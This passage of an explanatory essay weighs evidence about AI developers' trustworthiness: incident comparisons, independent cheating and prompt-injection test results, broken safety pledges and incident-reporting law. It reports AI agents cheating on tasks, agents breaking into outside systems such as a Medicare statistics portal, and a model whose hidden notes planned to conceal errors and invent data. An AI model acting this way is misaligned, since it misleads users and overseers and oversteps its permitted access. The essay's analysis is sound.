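One dispute about Anthropic, the developer of Claude, concerned its security rather than its models' behaviour. According to eSecurity Planet in October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral said its own agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules for outside security testing. Cathedral said it had followed research standards. If Anthropic neglected ordinary precautions, it wronged those customers. But intruders also get into well-run companies through their suppliers, so a break-in is weak evidence of carelessness until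 an independent investigator finds out how it happened.

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, released a product that harmed people directly. In August 2025 a journalist at The Verge reported that its video tool had produced topless clips of the singer Taylor Swift without a request for nudity. That December, users of the social network X gained a button for editing other people's pictures with Grok. Many used it to undress women, and some to make sexualised images of children. In January 2026 the company limited the feature to paying users and then, after an international outcry, said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. It could fairly say that users had asked for the pictures. But it had a public warning about a closely related tool, and its later restrictions suggest that it could have limited the feature from the start.

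| Case | Gravity | Culpability | Pattern | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents in outside systems | Small known harm, serious risk | Negligent, at least over Hugging Face | Several, with related causes | Reported technical fixes |
| OpenAI's late warning to Australia | Left a server exposed | Chose the timing; good faith unclear | Slow disclosure in other cases | Offered technical help |
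| OpenAI's silence about the wiki | Serious if it withheld a warning | Deliberate; reasons disputed | Outsiders exposed other incidents first | Began regular reports |
| Google's training penalty | No known outside harm | Accidental, perhaps careless | One known case | Published it |
| Intrusion at Anthropic | Exposed some customers' details | Unclear | One known case | Confirmed it, disputed the extent |
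| xAI's image editing | Grave | Reckless | Followed a related warning | Restricted it after an outcry |

For predicting what OpenAI will do the next time it discovers something embarrassing, its silence about the wiki is better evidence than the amount of damage. The agents damaged little besides a nearly abandoned website, so someone who ranked these cases by harm would put xAI's first and might overlook the wiki.

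### What belongs in a developer's record

A few notorious cases are a poor sample of a developer's conduct. Independent tests are harder for a developer to select or suppress. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker covering 17 tests, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives many of the results. In a test of how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 per cent.

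Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs, while its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent, more than xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9 per cent. The average of the two Google figures, 35.4 per cent, describes neither model. Yet two other Google models did best on a test of *prompt injection*, in which attackers hide malicious instructions in something the model reads. Attackers succeeded against them within 15 attempts only 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time. "Does Google make safe models?" is therefore a poor question, like "Do you trust the hospital?" A customer needs to know which model she will be using and for what. The gap between Neon and Flash would count against Google as a company if it knew how often Flash cheated and didn't warn its customers.

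OpenAI can have both the lowest cheating rate and a long list of misbehaving agents because Gray Swan tested a recent product, while most of OpenAI's reports concern earlier or unreleased models in training and testing. A low cheating rate in a product doesn't show that its maker tests new models safely or tells outsiders when something goes wrong.

Tests of the same thing can also disagree. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating rates measured by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit: 11 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 39 per cent for the next best model, Muse Spark 1.3, and 75 per cent or more for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. On Gray Swan's test, Opus 5.5 cheated in only 4.1 per cent of runs. The tests set different tasks and may count different things as cheating, so a model's rank is more informative than its exact percentage. Gray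 Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. It also develops tests with the chip maker Nvidia, but it does not obviously favour Nvidia, whose model did worst on prompt injection.

A developer's record also includes what it promises and how it organises itself. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes an index in which outside experts grade the main developers on their published policies, test results and answers to questions. No developer got more than a C+ in the December 2025 edition. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published fuller safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous models. But it says the frameworks have "weak teeth", and that some lack numerical limits, genuinely independent audits or a clear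 statement of who decides. It praises Anthropic for its openness and for testing whether models scheme.

The index is useful for comparing companies' commitments, but a company could raise its grade by writing a better framework without making its models any safer. In an overall grade, openness about policies can also offset harm to people who never read them.

A broken promise can be stronger evidence than a bad test score, because people choose whether to keep a promise. The AI safety campaigner Mikhail Samin argues in a 2025 essay that Anthropic is untrustworthy unless its governance changes. He accuses its leaders of letting early supporters believe that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and then advancing it. He also says that the company worked to weaken safety legislation and had some departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it.

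Anthropic has answers to each charge. It has long said publicly that it needs to build powerful models to study how to make them safe. It said its proposed changes to a California safety bill would make the bill work better, and in 2024 it told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. That year a co-founder said the company would stop using the agreements and would not enforce the old ones. The first charge is hard to judge because it depends on what people remember of private conversations. The charge about the agreements is the best supported, because Anthropic admitted using them. Those agreements could also have kept damaging evidence out of the company's record.

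In early 2026 Anthropic also dropped a pledge to stop training more powerful models if it could not show beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. It argued that pausing alone while less careful rivals continued would not make the world safer. This is the claim that the developer is needed, and it has to meet the same conditions here. The Future of Life Institute tells Anthropic to reverse the change. Anthropic announced the change, so it deceived nobody about its present policy. But people who had relied on the pledge learned that it would not bind the company when keeping it became a disadvantage.

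Critics have collected similar complaints about other developers:

- In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling superhuman AI. *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the team never received it. OpenAI broke up the team that year and said it would spread the work across the company.
- In 2025 sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking an international commitment by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing full safety information. Google said it was keeping its commitments.
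- xAI missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a finished safety framework and published one that August.

Lists of broken safety promises need to include kept promises too. Otherwise, the companies that promised most will account for most of the entries, and a company that never promised anything will look faultless. If the public punishes breaking a promise more severely than refusing to make one, developers will stop making promises.

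Counts of published incidents can also mislead, since the most open developer may have the longest list. OpenAI warns that its reports don't show how often misalignment occurs. The dates in the reports are more informative than the number of incidents. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done and at least another 29 to tell the agency. Who found the problem also matters. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems, and outside researchers exposed the wiki. A developer that usually finds its own failures and reports them within days deserves more trust than one with a shorter list that other people had to compile.

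### Low trust in polls

An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. People can think that because they worry about their jobs, without distrusting any particular developer. Even a poll about trust in developers would measure only public belief. Many respondents would never have heard of the wiki or Gray Swan's results, and some would give the same answer about any large company. Their distrust might still be correct, but finding that out requires evidence about the developers. Widespread use of chatbots doesn't show that developers are trustworthy either.

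### Choosing a model for medical questions

A woman who has just started taking tablets for high blood pressure has a sore knee and wants to know whether ibuprofen is safe with them. She usually asks ChatGPT such questions. Then she reads about the Medicare breach and wonders whether to switch to another chatbot.

The breach gives her almost no reason to. She is relying on the model to give accurate information about drugs, indicate when it is uncertain, and tell her when she needs a doctor. An unreleased agent's break-in at a statistics portal is very weak evidence about any of these. Although the story mentions Medicare, the agent was looking for figures on public spending and, as far as OpenAI could tell, accessed no patient records. OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach doesn't make the model's answer about ibuprofen less accurate. Her alternatives also come from companies whose agents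 may have done similar things.

She should be much more interested in another of OpenAI's reports. As Martin describes it, during the development of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's hidden notes included instructions to conceal errors from users and invent missing data. A model that did this when answering a question about drugs could hurt her. She doesn't know whether the model she uses behaves like that, so she should look for a recent independent test of how often it makes up medical facts. In 2025 OpenAI published HealthBench, a large test that uses criteria written by doctors. It is helpful, but OpenAI sells its models and so has an interest in how they score.

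The intrusion at Anthropic may matter to her too, although it is unrelated to medical knowledge. Anthropic says the intrusion exposed account details but no conversations. If she types her diagnoses into a chatbot, she has reason to ask how well its developer protects them, and she might leave out her name and date of birth. She should also ask a pharmacist before taking the ibuprofen, because some painkillers raise blood pressure and a short conversation is a small inconvenience compared with the harm a wrong answer could do.

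She could still stop using OpenAI's products in protest at how the company treated the Australian government. That would be reasonable, but she would be acting as a citizen and shouldn't expect better medical answers as a result.

### Deciding whether developers may regulate themselves

Now suppose she is deciding how to vote, and one party wants to leave safety to the developers. Under *self-regulation*, each developer would choose how to test its models, when to release them, and what to tell outsiders when something went wrong. Leaving that last choice to developers works only if they give timely warnings to the people they have endangered, even when no law requires it.

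The Medicare case shows that this can fail. Even without knowing whether OpenAI acted in bad faith, she has good reason to oppose letting developers decide when to report such breaches. If OpenAI did act in bad faith, then developers sometimes delay warnings for their own benefit. If it was honestly checking the facts, then even a well-meaning developer that sets its own timetable can leave a public agency's server exposed for a month.

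This was a single case at a single company, which would be a good reason not to close OpenAI or call every developer dishonest. But she is asking only for outside oversight, which needs much weaker grounds. Like the medical examiners' reviews, a duty to report would apply to everyone, without implying that anyone had done wrong. It would also protect bystanders such as Services Australia.

Developers' best evidence for self-regulation is that they have voluntarily disclosed many failures. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set up a regular process for doing so in September 2026, and a developer that publishes embarrassing cases deserves credit. But OpenAI had promised this framework only after outsiders exposed the wiki, and it can change or abandon a voluntary process whenever it likes. Developers seem to see this problem too. According to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní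 dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that reporting such incidents was currently at their discretion and that they would welcome a legal duty to do it.

Evidence that self-regulation failed doesn't show that a law would have worked. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. The government's own systems had also missed the break-in. European rules already set reporting deadlines, which Nolan gives as 15 days for serious incidents and two for the most severe. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, notes that the deadlines in the European code OpenAI signed don't cover events like the one on the wiki. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog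 the Midas Project, told *Fortune* that American transparency laws don't cover such events either. So a useful law would have to specify which events count, how soon developers must report them, and who will read the reports.

Australia's government has announced a plan along these lines. It wants a regulator that can penalise developers for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks. It is also considering criminal penalties for developers that don't take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties. That should make developers more willing to report incidents.

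The voter might know about the breach and still think that developers' own engineers are best placed to design most tests, or that a badly written law would burden small companies and miss the worst dangers. To decide whether developers should have the final say on releasing a model, she would need to know how often their judgement had been wrong, and she can't learn that from one break-in during an internal test.

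The delay counts most against self-regulation in this case. If OpenAI had noticed the break-in the next morning, telephoned Services Australia at once and published an account within the week, the case would be much weaker evidence that developers need a legal duty to report, even though the agent would have done the same things and OpenAI would have been just as careless in letting it loose. A faster response would not have changed how much reason the woman with the sore knee has to trust the chatbot's answer about ibuprofen.
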